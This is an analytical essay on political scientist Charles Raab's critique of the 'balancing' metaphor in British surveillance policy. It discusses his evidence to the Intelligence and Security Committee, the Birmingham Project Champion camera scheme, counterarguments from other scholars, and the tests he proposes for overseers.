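# Charles Raab on security, privacy and the limits of the "balancing" metaphor

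## Charles Raab and the meanings of privacy and security

Charles Raab is a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh who studies privacy, surveillance and the regulation of both. He argues that governments frame surveillance policy badly when they describe it as a balance between an individual's privacy and everyone's security. He says both words have several meanings, some of which overlap, and the balancing metaphor makes this hard to see.

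Raab has long researched policing and advised public bodies. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Emeritus Charles Raab* page lists earlier research on European police co-operation. A biography from CPDP, a data protection conference, lists his work advising a House of Lords inquiry into surveillance in 2009 and his membership of ethics bodies for the Home Office and Police Scotland. He told Parliament that he claimed no special expertise on the intelligence agencies.

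Raab developed his argument over nearly twenty years. The title of "From Balancing to Steering", a 1999 chapter on data protection, already states the objection. In *The Governance of Privacy* (2006), he and Colin Bennett criticised the habit of treating privacy only as an individual's right. *Privacy, Social Values and the Public Interest* (2012) reviews the literature on what privacy does for society, and *Privacy as a Security Value* (2014), written for a volume in honour of the Norwegian scholar Jon Bing, discusses how privacy overlaps with security. Raab applied these ideas to the intelligence agencies in two shorter texts, his evidence to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (Raab, 2014) and the 2017 chapter *Security, Privacy and Oversight*, which reuses several paragraphs of the evidence almost word for word.

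### The Committee's question and the Foreign Secretary's answer

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about mass surveillance by that agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, was examining the law on intercepting private communications. It widened the inquiry in October and called for evidence in December. In its *Privacy and Security Inquiry* (2013), the committee asked what balance to strike between "the individual right to privacy" and "the collective right to security".

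They added more precise questions about whether the answer differs between internet communications and closed-circuit cameras, and how far it might be "necessary and proportionate" to collect innocent people's communications to find the dangerous ones. They also asked whether recording that a call took place is less intrusive than recording what the callers said. Raab objected to the opening sentence.

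In a submission dated 7 February 2014, Raab called that sentence "mistaken, rhetorical and imprecise". He argued that the Committee had treated privacy as valuable only to individuals, assumed that national security and personal privacy are opposed, and left "security" undefined. The practical harm comes from contrasting a "collective right" to security with an "individual right" to privacy. People then tend to conclude that the many should prevail over the one, and they do so more quickly when they fear terrorism.

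Other witnesses had similar doubts. Access (2015), a digital rights organisation, objected to setting the two values against each other and doubted that a "collective right" to security has any basis in law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives some support to the second point. Raab (2017) quotes it in *Privacy, Security, Surveillance and Regulation*, a lecture to Edinburgh informatics students. The Charter grants "liberty and security of person" to "everyone", in much the same form as it grants respect for private life. On that wording, security is an individual right too. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, made a narrower complaint in *The Information Commissioner's submission* (2014), that the Committee was inquiring into "private" communications when existing legislation did not define "private".

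The Committee kept its framing in the report it published in March 2015. Raab's best example of that framing comes from a speech Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond gave two days earlier at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. In the *Foreign Secretary Intelligence and Security speech* (2015), Hammond described his listeners as "individuals who seek privacy for ourselves and our families" and also as "citizens who demand protection by our government". He then spoke of a "vital balancing act between the privacy we desire and the security we need".

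Raab points out that the sentence associates privacy with individuals and desire, and security with citizens and need. He suggests that the rhetorical effect would be quite different if citizens needed privacy and individuals desired security. Most people would give up something they desire for something they need, so the original wording places security above privacy before anyone has looked at a particular surveillance power.

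The rest of the speech supports this reading. A few lines later Hammond set the agencies' "need" for access to communications against the "legitimate concern" of law-abiding people about intrusion, repeating the same ranking. But he also said that the public was right to question the agencies' powers, and the individuals and citizens he refers to are the same people. A close reading of one speech can show which conclusion the usual vocabulary makes easy to reach, which is all Raab needs from it, but it cannot establish how ministers decide individual cases.

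### The basic terms

Privacy has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some authors think the concept has no unity, only a family resemblance among its uses. Roughly, a person has privacy to the extent that others do not watch, intrude on or find out about them without good reason. Instead of a definition, Raab gives his students a list of seven types of privacy that Rachel Finn, David Wright and Michael Friedewald drew up in 2013: privacy of the person, of behaviour, of communication, of data and image, of thoughts and feelings, of location and space, and of association.

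Information privacy is the part of privacy that concerns the collection, use and sharing of personal data. An officer who searches a bedroom and writes nothing down invades someone's privacy but not their information privacy. Data protection is narrower still, and refers to the law and regulation that govern the handling of personal data. Raab uses "surveillance" to cover watching, listening, tracking, sensing, monitoring personal data and analysing large datasets. Some of these can be done without creating a record to which data protection law would apply.

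Balancing means deciding between privacy and security by treating them as weights on a scale, and people use the word for both the method and its result. Calling the relationship a trade-off assumes that more of one value must mean less of the other. A person can doubt that assumption and still weigh the two values, because stronger access controls on a hospital's database give patients more privacy and more security, while a wiretap may force a choice between them.

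Two legal tests also recur in this debate. Necessity concerns whether a measure that limits a right is needed for a legitimate aim. Proportionality concerns whether what the measure achieves justifies the harm it does to the right. In the Committee's example of collecting innocent people's communications, bulk collection fails the necessity test if investigators could find the same plotters by watching known suspects. If they could not, a court or an overseer still has to decide whether the plots they stop justify the intrusion on everybody else. Raab wants overseers, the independent bodies that scrutinize police or intelligence agencies, to apply both tests rigorously. He accepts limits on privacy for good reason, but wants the reason argued for rather than merely asserted.

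### What one person's privacy does for others

Most people asked why privacy matters would probably mention dignity, embarrassment or the wish for some peace. These reasons concern its benefit to the individual. Privacy also has a social value, which is its benefit to relationships, society and democracy. In his lecture, Raab sets out the three kinds of social value that the American political scientist Priscilla Regan identified in *Legislating Privacy* (1995).

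Privacy has a common value because everyone has an interest in a right to it, even though people disagree about what to keep private. One person might keep her medical records private but tell anyone who asks what she earns, while her neighbour does the reverse, but both would be worse off without the right.

Privacy has public value because it supports democracy. It protects free speech and free association, and it limits the state's power over citizens. Raab quotes with approval an example from RUSI's own 2015 review of surveillance: journalists and lawyers who challenge the state cannot do their jobs properly unless they are confident that nobody is spying on them. A journalist's privacy also benefits newspaper readers who have never met the journalist and may have no important secrets of their own.

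The idea of collective value comes from economics. Some goods, such as clean air, cannot be divided among individuals, so everyone gets them or no one does, and markets supply them poorly. Raab applies this idea to systems with privacy built in from the start. If a company encrypts every message on its service by default, so that only the sender and recipient can read it, all users are protected, even those who never thought about it. If it sells encryption as an extra, the informed and the well-off buy it and the rest go without. Bennett and Raab compared this outcome to gated communities. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the idea of privacy as a collective value. If people can buy privacy for themselves, then some privacy is an ordinary private good, and the collective value belongs to the design of shared systems more than to privacy in general.

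This matters because an interest that belongs to one person does badly against an interest that belongs to everyone. Solove (2011), in *Why Privacy Isn't Merely an Individual Right*, reports that the sociologist Amitai Etzioni regards privacy as a licence that exempts some acts from the scrutiny of the community, and denies that it trumps the common good. Raab agrees that the right is not absolute, but objects that Etzioni's contrast puts the common good on one side only. If privacy also supports free elections, a free press and ordinary trust between people, a government that overrides it sacrifices one public interest for another. Raab writes that to ignore this is "to put a thumb on the 'balancing' scale".

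Regan's categories also suggest, though Raab does not draw this inference, that some surveillance does far more social damage than other kinds. Collecting a whole population's call records reduces everyone's privacy, even if analysts open hardly any of them, while a warrant to tap one suspect's phone has very little effect on other people's privacy.

How far judges think this way is less clear. Raab says that academics increasingly recognise privacy's value beyond the individual, and that this value is "appreciated in constitutional argument and judicial decision". David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, quoted a Canadian Supreme Court judgment that ties privacy to "a thriving democratic society". But in *A Socialised Conceptualisation of Individual Privacy*, Mead (2017) read 27 British cases about privacy and the media and found that judges justified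 privacy almost exclusively by its worth to the individual. One of the few exceptions is the model Naomi Campbell's case against the *Daily Mirror* over its report of her treatment for addiction, in which Lord Carswell remarked that publicity might deter other people from continuing with Narcotics Anonymous. Mead counts even this as a lesser sort of social interest, because it belongs to a small group connected to the claimant rather than to citizens at large.

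Mead's sample suggests that Raab's description fits the scholars better than it fits British judges. It does not refute Raab, because it is small and leaves out state surveillance, where the democratic argument is strongest.

### Whose security, and what kind

Raab thinks politicians use "security" so broadly that it could mean nearly anything. He counted eighteen uses of "security" and eleven of "safe" or "safety" in Hammond's speech, and found that the 2015 Conservative and Labour manifestos used such words about banking, cycling, retirement and the Green Belt, the protected countryside around English cities.

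Raab makes two divisions, one of which is by level. Apart from the security of individuals, there is "collective" security, which can mean the security of the international order, a nation, a locality, a neighbourhood or a social group. Raab says that the claims of each level against privacy will differ, and so will any way of reconciling them. He gives no examples, but two can be added here. Cameras in one shopping street may drive thieves into the next, which makes the first street safer but not the town. And when the police watch a minority closely for the sake of the nation's security, members of that minority are part of the nation but may be less secure if the attention leads to wrongful stops and arrests. In both cases, a phrase like "our collective right to security" doesn't specify who becomes more secure.

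The other division is between objective security, the probability of harm, and subjective security, the feeling of being safe or unsafe. One can change without the other. A new camera may reassure residents without preventing any burglaries, and a well-publicised crime may frighten a town where crime is falling.

The difference matters for the legal tests because, as Raab points out, no one can say whether a measure is necessary without saying what it is for. Police who want to reduce burglaries should produce burglary figures. If their aim is to reassure residents, they need survey evidence, and they face the harder question of how much intrusion a feeling can justify. Raab does not dismiss feelings, and he notes Anderson's view that the public's sense of safety may sometimes justify a necessary and proportionate limit on privacy. Feelings can also count against a measure, since people who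 believe the state is reading their messages may feel unsafe. Raab asks how to reconcile the objective and the subjective but offers no rule for doing so.

In his lecture, Raab lists nine types of security, including environmental, cultural and socio-economic security. He also quotes a 1994 UN report that defined human security by things that did not happen: a child who did not die, a job that was not cut, "a dissident who was not silenced". Under that definition, surveillance can damage security directly.

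Raab's list, which runs from computer networks to language and religion, uses "security" about as loosely as the manifestos he makes fun of, and a word that covers everything doesn't help anyone choose between policies. The best defence of the list is that he uses it to make officials be specific. A minister's claim that a policy "will lower the probability of a bomb on the Underground" is much easier to check than a claim that it "will keep us secure".

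### Privacy as a form of security

Raab argues that privacy is itself, in some respects, a security value, since people want it partly because it keeps them safe. His plainest example is the home. To be secure at home, he writes, is "to inhabit a protected private space", which is one of the things privacy means. He adds that people use such a refuge for solitude, but also to meet, talk and organise out of sight of the state or of companies.

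Encryption protects both privacy and security. Access told the Committee that websites which encrypt their traffic by default keep users' communications confidential and protect users and the company's servers from intruders. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also links privacy and security by requiring whoever handles personal data to keep it secure against theft, loss and damage.

The third strand is precaution. Governments justify counter-terrorism measures as a defence against dangers that may never occur, and Raab observes that privacy campaigners reason in the same way about governments. They are often driven by fear, invoke the precautionary principle, and ask for impact assessments to minimise risk. He does not mean this as a criticism. Anyone who finds such caution sensible in a security service has at least some reason to take it seriously in a citizen. Raab cites authoritarian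 states as an example of what citizens are guarding against, because surveillance there deprives people of both privacy and personal security.

Raab found support for his view in a US report. After the Snowden disclosures, President Obama appointed a Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, which published its report, with forty-six recommendations, in December 2013. The report's first principle, which Raab quoted to the Committee within weeks, was that the US government must protect "two different forms of security: national security and personal privacy". The group took the idea from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which gives people a right "to be secure in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches.

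The older way of speaking persisted, however. The White House's *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013) page, which announced the report, described recommendations "designed to protect national security" while "respecting" a commitment to privacy. This wording again made security the goal and privacy a constraint on it.

The Fourth Amendment gives a reason to think that the overlap between privacy and security cannot remove the conflict between them. National security is protection from attackers, while the security in the Fourth Amendment is protection from the government's own officers. A measure against one of these threats can increase exposure to the other. Encryption, for example, keeps thieves out of a bank customer's account but also keeps GCHQ out of a plotter's messages. Access was right to call privacy and security "mutually reinforcing" when the intruder is a thief,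 but the claim is harder to defend when it is an investigator with a lawful warrant.

Raab concedes this, writing that "conflict may occur" even for someone who sees privacy as a security value, because what makes the group secure can still clash with what makes one person secure. To that extent he agrees with Hammond, who told his audience that there would always be a tension. The concession also counts against Raab's stronger description, a page earlier, of the relationship between privacy and security as "overlapping or even isomorphic", meaning identical in form. "Overlapping" is easier to defend, because people sometimes want privacy for reasons that have very little to do with safety, as when someone draws the curtains before dancing alone in the kitchen.

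The overlap does change the standing of the two sides. If privacy is seen as a comfort and security as a need, privacy will usually give way, and few people will ask for a justification. But when both sides can claim to protect someone from harm, an official who wants a power can't justify it just by appealing to "security". The official has to say whose security it would improve, against what danger, and how much it would reduce the security of others. Raab says more cautiously that the connection "throws into question" an unstated, unequal weighting. It does not supply the correct weights, and he doubts that anyone could.

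## Why Raab says privacy and security cannot simply be weighed

Raab questions the weights given to privacy and security, and he also thinks that nobody has explained what the scale is, what goes on it or who reads it. His evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee contains most of the argument, which this report divides into four premises. Defenders of balancing can answer some of them better than others.

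### 1. There is no common metric and no known equilibrium

Privacy and security can be weighed against each other only if they share a "common metric", an assumption Raab calls "doubtfully warranted". Police can count burglaries and pollsters can count people who feel watched, but there is no way to convert one count into the other. The metaphor also implies an equilibrium, and nobody has said where that is. Raab observes that how safe the country needs to be is "never explained or debated", so an official who promises to restore the balance has no agreed target.

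The Independent Surveillance Review (2015) by RUSI, the defence think tank, also called the metaphor misleading and said that "there is no metric for 'weighing' different rights". According to IAI's *Under Surveillance*, the panel included former heads of the three British intelligence agencies, who had no obvious motive to make surveillance harder to justify.

The review drew on Raab's work, though. It describes a "common and repeated assumption" among politicians, the media and the public that the issue is national security versus personal privacy. That sentence follows his 2014 submission almost word for word but does not cite him. The next paragraph quotes another of his remarks and cites his evidence to the Committee in a footnote, so the panel clearly knew his work. Its agreement suggests that he persuaded some experienced people, which is weaker support for his view than if they had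 reached it independently.

The obvious reply is that people compare unlike goods every day. Someone may sensibly take a worse-paid job to live near an ailing parent, even though no unit measures both money and duty. In *Privacy Versus Security* (2007), the American philosopher Kenneth Himma says it is permissible to disclose one innocent person's most private information if that is the only way to save another's life, but wrong to expose the secrets of a thousand people to spare one person a badly bruised leg. Most readers will probably agree with both judgments, and anyone who does has compared privacy with security without a common unit.

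This refutes the claim that the two values cannot be compared, but it doesn't provide a way to measure one against the other. Himma says a real method would have to rank the interests within each value, add them up across people, and estimate how likely a measure is to deliver the intended security. He asks whether one life outweighs the most private information of ten people, or a hundred, or a thousand, and admits that he lacks "even the beginnings of a theoretical account". He also says that the easy cases are theoretically uninteresting, unlike contested powers such as those in the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Himma therefore doesn't refute Raab's premise for the contested cases.

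Everyday comparisons also differ from surveillance in who bears the loss. The person who takes the worse-paid job has both the loss and the gain, whereas a surveillance measure often takes privacy from some people to protect others.

### 2. "Balance" does not say whose privacy is set against whose security

Raab asks how anyone could know how much privacy should outweigh how much security, and he adds "(and whose)" to both. A plan for more than 200 cameras in and around mainly Muslim areas of Birmingham shows why those words matter. *Protecting information privacy* (Raab and Goold, 2011), which Raab wrote with the law lecturer Benjamin Goold for the Equality and Human Rights Commission, mentions the plan in one sentence, about the lack of public consultation and the threat to individual privacy. It does not use the plan to make this point about whose privacy and security are at stake. Most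 of the detail comes from *Project Champion Review* (Thornton, 2010), an inquiry by the chief constable of another force, with Goold among her outside advisers.

In 2007 West Midlands Police thwarted a plot to kidnap and behead a Muslim soldier, and that summer terrorists left car bombs in London and drove a jeep into Glasgow airport. Officers in Birmingham were struggling to follow suspects through residential streets without being noticed. They proposed a "net" of cameras around two areas, Alum Rock and Sparkhill, and got £3 million from the Home Office for it. Number-plate cameras would cover 106 lanes of traffic. Thirty-eight video cameras would send footage only to the counter-terrorism unit, and 49 more cameras would be hidden.

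The police would have monitored everyone who drove into or out of the two areas, where about 65 per cent of residents were Asian. Most of the number-plate data would have gone to a national database open to every force in the country. The scheme was meant to protect potential victims of terrorism anywhere in Britain, some of them Muslims like the soldier. Senior officers also promised less local crime, but the force had no plan for using the video in ordinary policing, and Thornton concluded that residents would not have received the promised benefits. They would have given up privacy that people elsewhere kept, mainly for the security of the whole country.

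The police spoke to council leaders in February 2008 and briefed local councillors in April 2009, a year after the Home Office approved the money. Thornton found that officers wanted approval rather than opinions, and called the consultation "too little too late". Residents began asking questions in 2010, when the cameras were already going up. The force halted the project after a public meeting that July and later agreed to remove the cameras.

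The Birmingham Post reported that the chief constable, Chris Sims, apologised for getting the balance between counter-terrorism and intrusion "so wrong". The metaphor can be used to express regret, but it suggests that the police gave too much weight to counter-terrorism. The main complaint was that they had singled out particular neighbourhoods without asking the residents or telling them plainly why, which would have been just as true with half as many cameras.

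The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made this point about distribution in "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003), which Raab cites in both his evidence and his 2017 chapter. Waldron warned that a majority may become safer by reducing a minority's liberty, whereas talk of balance suggests that everyone gives up a little liberty and becomes a little safer. He also warned that reducing liberty increases the state's power to do harm, and he wanted evidence that a sacrifice would make people safer rather than merely satisfy a wish to see something done. Raab shares all three concerns, applies them to privacy, and adds that the loss of a minority's privacy also harms the wider society.

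A defender of balancing can rightly answer that a good balancer would ask whose privacy and whose security are at stake, and would give extra weight to a burden that falls on one group. The defender can also rightly say that surveillance that follows evidence will fall unevenly, and that filming all of Birmingham to be fair to Alum Rock would have been worse. Premise 2 shows only that an official can speak sincerely of "balance" without ever looking at the facts that made Project Champion objectionable. It does not show that weighing is impossible or that uneven surveillance is always unjust.

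### 3. It names no method, no decider and no way to challenge the result

Raab says a proposal to balance privacy and security is "silent about the method", about who decides, and about how anyone could contest the outcome. He also told his students that "balance" may be a noun or a verb. A minister who says the government has balanced privacy and security may mean that officials considered both, or that the result is fair to both. Officials can consider both without reaching a fair result.

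In Birmingham it was hard to say who had done the balancing. The police authority, the local body that was supposed to hold the force to account, discussed the project in private and delegated the purchasing to the chief constable and its own chief executive. It regarded the cameras as an operational matter outside its remit. The head of the counter-terrorism unit ran the project board, which concentrated on delivering the system on time and within budget. Thornton lists several occasions when someone could have asked whether the police should put a semi-residential area under permanent surveillance. Some councillors raised concerns at the 2009 briefing, and she thought senior officers should have responded to them.

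The law might not have helped the residents much either. Thornton found very little evidence that the force had considered the legal framework, but a commentator in The Register's *Project Champion Report misses targets* (2010) argued that the scheme would have complied fully with existing data protection law.

Courts are the best counterexample to Raab's claim that privacy and security cannot simply be weighed. A court that balances two interests identifies the parties and publishes its reasons, and a higher court can often overturn the result. Raab himself recommends studying published judgments to see, and perhaps dispute, how the weighing is done. His criticism therefore applies much more to politicians who use "balance" as a slogan than to courts, leaving aside whether the courts' proportionality test is itself a form of balancing. He still worries that intelligence agencies make their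 decisions much less openly than courts do.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that in an emergency the executive should strike the balance and the courts should largely defer to it, because the executive can act faster and knows more. This settles who should decide, which is one of the gaps Raab complains of, but it makes another gap worse by making decisions harder to challenge just when the government is claiming the most power. Raab quotes the intelligence scholar Peter Gill, who observes that the pressure to relax oversight is greatest when fear is at its height, when oversight is also more needed.

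### 4. Calling one side collective and the other individual decides the matter in advance

Raab objects to these labels because they lead people to side with the many against the one. He says people rarely ask, "How much security should we give up to protect privacy?", and he sees this as another sign of bias. People usually ask how much privacy to give up for security, which treats security as fixed.

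Yet societies often give up security for privacy. The police would find more illegal weapons if they could search any home at will, and lawyer-client confidentiality protects some guilty people. Few voters want to abolish these protections, though many would be shocked to hear a minister describe them as a decision to accept more crime.

The labels may matter less than Raab thinks. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni calls basic security "the paramount human good" because all other political goods depend on it. Himma reaches a similar ranking without appealing to the collective. He says that if someone credibly threatened his life and attached him to a lie detector, he would truthfully answer any question, and he would be surprised if any rational person chose differently. In that example, he puts his own security ahead of his own privacy. Himma also argues that the main theories of what makes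 a state legitimate, from the social contract to utilitarianism, imply that security generally comes first.

These arguments are strongest when survival and basic order are at stake. Many surveillance powers offer a smaller benefit, such as a slightly lower chance of a rare event. Himma recognizes this difference and thinks it obviously false that a state could sacrifice all privacy for the slightest gain in security. He also doubts that letting investigators inspect library records makes anyone safer from terrorists. If he is right, his principle doesn't justify that power. He and Raab would probably ask for much the same evidence about a particular measure.

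Raab says that ignoring the collective value of privacy puts a thumb on the scale. But a thumb can only falsify a reading if there is a true one, which Raab doubts in premise 1. He could reply that people can recognise a biased procedure without knowing the right result, as they would if a referee wore one team's shirt. That reply is fair, but it makes premise 4 an objection only to unfair weighing, so someone could accept the premise and continue to weigh privacy against security, but more fairly.

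### How much of the idea survives

President Obama's Review Group, whose first principle treated privacy as a form of security, took a middle position on balancing. Its 2013 report said that the idea has "an important element of truth" but is also "inadequate and misleading", because some safeguards are not open to balancing at all. In a free society, it said, officials should never use surveillance for any of these purposes:

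- punishing political opponents
- limiting what people may say or how they worship
- silencing legitimate critics and dissenters
- doing favours for particular companies or industries
- giving the country's own firms an unfair edge over competitors
- favouring or burdening people because of their religion, ethnicity, race or gender

The group's list would rule out tapping a rival's phone even if a president could weigh privacy against security perfectly. But the list bans only certain purposes, which limits its reach. Project Champion's stated aim in Birmingham was to track terrorist suspects, so a ban on surveillance *in order to* burden a religious group might not have stopped it, although much of the burden fell on Muslims. The group still weighed privacy against security in matters outside the list, and Raab notes that it kept using the word "balancing" as it developed its recommendations.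 He concedes that the habit may be "inescapably built into our mindset".

Posner and Vermeule give the clearest account of the element of truth in the balancing metaphor. They describe a frontier of the best available combinations of security and liberty. A government that has not reached the frontier can improve both at once. They argue that a competent government will already have made those improvements, so more of one will then mean less of the other. Premise 1 does not refute this argument, because a trade-off does not require a common unit. A cook with one oven must choose between bread and a roast even without a common unit for comparing them.

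The argument depends on the government's competence, and Project Champion reflects badly on that competence. The project threatened residents' privacy, and BBC News' *'Mistakes made' over Birmingham surveillance cameras* reported a finding that it had set relations with the Muslim community back ten years. Such damage also harms security if it makes people less willing to talk to the police.

*Surveillance, Privacy and Security* (Friedewald, Burgess and colleagues, 2017) gives general reasons to expect such waste. A mass surveillance system sensitive enough to catch threats reliably also flags more people than the police can investigate. Thinking in trade-offs encourages officials to demand more surveillance without asking whether it works, as if any loss of privacy must bring some security. The burden of proof is also backwards, since investigators need strong grounds to watch one suspect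 for a limited time but can justify watching everyone by citing a general threat. The frontier still exists, but citizens have good reason to ask for evidence that the government has reached it before they accept that they have to choose between privacy and security.

### What the public values

Raab took part in PRISMS, an EU-funded project on how citizens see privacy and security. In 2014 its interviewers telephoned about 27,000 people, roughly a thousand in each of 27 EU countries. They asked how important people found various aspects of privacy and security, and how they felt about particular surveillance practices. Raab reports in his lecture that both mattered to people, and that how much they valued one was not significantly related to how much they valued the other. If people thought in terms of a trade-off, those who valued security most should have valued privacy less.

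This is good evidence against a common assumption about how people think, but it cannot show that policies never force a choice. Across a population, a love of travel may be unrelated to a wish to save, but each person still has to decide what to do with the same money. It is also easy to tell an interviewer that two things are important. The Independent Surveillance Review noted that people tend to want both maximum privacy and maximum security, and it quoted the polling company Ipsos MORI as saying that stated concern about data privacy and actual behaviour are "barely nodding acquaintances".

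Raab had warned the Committee against basing rights on opinion polls. He was objecting to officials who say that the public doesn't care about privacy, as if a right were valid only while a majority supported it, and he added that the surveys are hard to interpret and "often severely flawed". The warning applies to Himma, who supports his ranking with a 2004 Harris poll in which 67 per cent of Americans favoured closer monitoring of bank and credit card transactions. It applies equally to anyone who would use PRISMS to prove that privacy deserves protection. Almost all the respondents to a national poll on the Birmingham cameras would have been people who would never drive past one.

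## What Raab proposes in place of balancing

Raab ended his evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee by suggesting that it rewrite its question to ask how to make sure that security claims "are not the default" when they compete with other rights. He gives no formula for answering this. In his 2017 chapter, he says that "formulaic methods or rhetoric" cannot settle conflicts between security and rights, and that people have to consider each case, or each class of cases, in the light of general principles.

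The main change under Raab's question is that the agency has to show why it needs a new power. If the question is about balance, a citizen who objects has to show that privacy outweighs security, which few people could do. Raab also says that nobody should accept the agency's claims permanently, so a power that Parliament granted in the month after a bombing would presumably need a fresh defence some years later.

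Raab also wants "no presumption in favour of one side", which is in slight tension with putting the burden of argument on those who would infringe privacy. A planning inspector can make a developer justify a tower block without being biased against tower blocks, so putting the burden on one party doesn't rule out a fair judgment. But when the arguments are evenly matched, the party with the burden loses, so Raab's question slightly favours privacy in close cases. He would probably accept that, since he treats privacy as a fundamental right that governments may infringe only for good reason.

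A better objection for the agencies, which Raab does not address, is that evidence is often scarcest for the threats people fear most. An agency may be able to show that phone records helped to convict drug dealers, but it can't show how often a new power would stop a kind of attack nobody has tried. If Raab requires a track record, he will rule out some sensible precautions, but if he accepts any plausible story about a future attack, security will remain the default in practice. Time limits on new powers would ease the problem and suit his view that acceptance should never be permanent, but he does not mention them in his evidence.

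### What overseers would have to ask

Raab lists six things for overseers to examine: the purpose, effectiveness, necessity, proportionality, legitimacy and legality of what the agencies do. He doesn't define them all or work through a case. Suppose that a police force wants to record the number plate of every car entering a city and keep the records for two years. On the ordinary meanings of Raab's terms, overseers would ask:

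- what the force wants the records for, such as tracing terrorist suspects or catching car thieves (purpose)
- how often such records have helped with that elsewhere (effectiveness)
- whether the force could manage with one month's records, or with the plates of known suspects only (necessity)
- whether the crimes it expects to solve justify keeping a diary of every driver's movements (proportionality)
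- whether the law allows it (legality)
- whether the force has been open with the people it will record, and has a proper claim to act on their behalf (legitimacy)

A weak scheme can fail several of these tests before anyone has to weigh privacy against security. Project Champion, the Birmingham camera scheme, probably would have done so, because the promise of less local crime would have failed the effectiveness test.

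How well the tests work depends on the people who apply them. Raab describes oversight as having two steps. First, the agencies give overseers an account of their work, which the overseers should probe for evidence and challenge with alternative accounts. The overseers then account for themselves to Parliament and the public, who cannot see most of the evidence. He worries that the overseers belong to a "tightly-knit" community of security, defence and foreign-policy people, who may never think to ask certain questions. He wants them to be independent of both the agencies and the government, and to know enough about technology to follow what the agencies tell them. He admits that he sees "no clear solutions" to the secrecy itself.

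### Whether proportionality brings balancing back

Overseers can apply five of the six tests without balancing, but proportionality is harder to separate from it. David Anderson, the reviewer of terrorism legislation, wrote in his 2015 report that proportionality under the European Convention on Human Rights "is determined via a balancing exercise" between the state's interest in protecting national security and the seriousness of the interference with a person's private life. Raab wants overseers to apply this test rigorously, so his proposal seems to require the balancing he rejected.

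Raab quotes Anderson's sentence without alarm, saying that Anderson used the word mostly within a legal framework and that this "invites a more nuanced resolution" of the two values. He also quotes the Independent Surveillance Review, which rejected the metaphor of weighing but thought it feasible to set "robust standards that must be met in adjusting rights to one another". Neither passage fully resolves the difficulty, because someone who adjusts one right to another still has to decide how far to move each, and the lack of a common metric is as much a problem for a judge as for a minister.

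Raab's proposal is better described as limiting balancing than as replacing it. By the time a court considers proportionality, it should know what the measure is for, whether it works and whether something milder would do. The court's reasons are also open to appeal, which deals with most of Raab's complaints about ministers who announce that they have struck the right balance. The court must still make a final judgment that no one can calculate, and two careful judges may differ about it. If that judgment counts as a form of balancing, Raab has not replaced balancing altogether, though most of his argument still holds.

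The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt defends the word more directly. She treats balance as a demand for safeguards, not as a trade-off in which citizens simply give up privacy for security. On this view, a loss of privacy is a reason to strengthen citizens' protection. A government that gives the police a new power to read messages, for example, owes citizens a safeguard in return, such as a judge's approval beforehand or a way to complain afterwards.

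Hildebrandt and Raab would probably agree about most practical measures, because nearly everything he recommends is a safeguard. One advantage of her keeping the word "balance" is that politicians are unlikely to give it up. But ministers can also use safeguards to make a bad power look respectable. *The Distribution of Privacy Risks* (Raab and Bennett, 1998) discusses a similar criticism of data protection law, that it manages surveillance without stopping its gradual spread. An organisation can collect its data lawfully, keep it accurate, store it securely and let people see their files, and still build an enormous system of records. Raab's tests of purpose and necessity are useful because they allow an overseer to say no, while a demand for safeguards can end with the government adding one more and carrying on.

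### Steering

The title of Raab's 1999 chapter, "From Balancing to Steering", names an alternative to balancing, but steering plays no part in the argument he put to the Committee fifteen years later. His other work on data protection from around that time gives some idea of what the term could mean.

Raab and Bennett observed that regulators faced pressure to "seek 'balances'" between an organisation and the people whose data it holds, but knew far more about the organisation. A bank can tell a regulator what a new restriction would cost, while its customers appear only as "data subjects", with no age, income or state of health, although some may be in much more danger than others. Raab and Bennett compared this to medieval maps that showed Europe in detail but hardly showed the lands beyond the sea. In practice, they wrote, balancing set "the Identikit data subject against the drawn-from-life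 portrait of the data user". They wanted regulators to find out which groups ran which risks, but acknowledged that nobody yet had reliable evidence on whether, for instance, poor people had less information privacy than rich people.

In an undated abstract, apparently from around 2000, Raab describes privacy protection as a system with at least six kinds of participant: regulators, governments, businesses, the public, pressure groups (with the media) and technology developers. The system has no easily identifiable "top" from which anyone could impose the right result. The participants have to negotiate privacy protection, and no single instrument can provide it, because each depends on action elsewhere in the system. A law requiring companies to protect data, for example, does little if engineers have never heard of it and customers don't know how to complain.

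*Steering* suits this picture better than *balancing* because it requires continued attention, whereas someone who strikes a balance can then stop. This is an interpretation of the word, and Raab does not use it in the abstract.

Raab and Koops (2009), in *Privacy Actors, Performances and the Future of Privacy Protection*, argue that designing privacy protection instruments is a political process involving conflicting interests, not a neutral choice of the right tool. Researchers should therefore study who takes part, where and when, and who has the power. Bennett and Raab (2018), in *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"*, prefer to speak of "privacy regimes" rather than a toolbox, because instruments can support or obstruct one another. They point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which builds impact assessments, codes of practice and privacy by design into the law. Twenty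 years earlier, many Europeans had regarded privacy-enhancing technology as an optional extra.

The idea applies less well to the intelligence agencies. A bank's customers can complain, change banks or talk to a journalist, but the targets of secret surveillance usually don't know they are targets, so they can hardly negotiate. Most of the other participants are also shut out. Raab told his students that the usual regulatory instruments protect personal data and do not cover surveillance that involves no collection or storage of such data. Steering also needs a goal, which Raab's description of the participants does not provide. If the government has most of the power in the negotiation, it may well steer towards the result it would have called a balance.

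### The recommendations of 2011

Raab set out his most detailed programme of legal reform in a report he wrote with Benjamin Goold for the Equality and Human Rights Commission. They concluded that Britain's approach to information privacy was "fundamentally flawed". They blamed a patchwork of statutes, codes and court decisions that several commissioners supervised and few citizens could understand.

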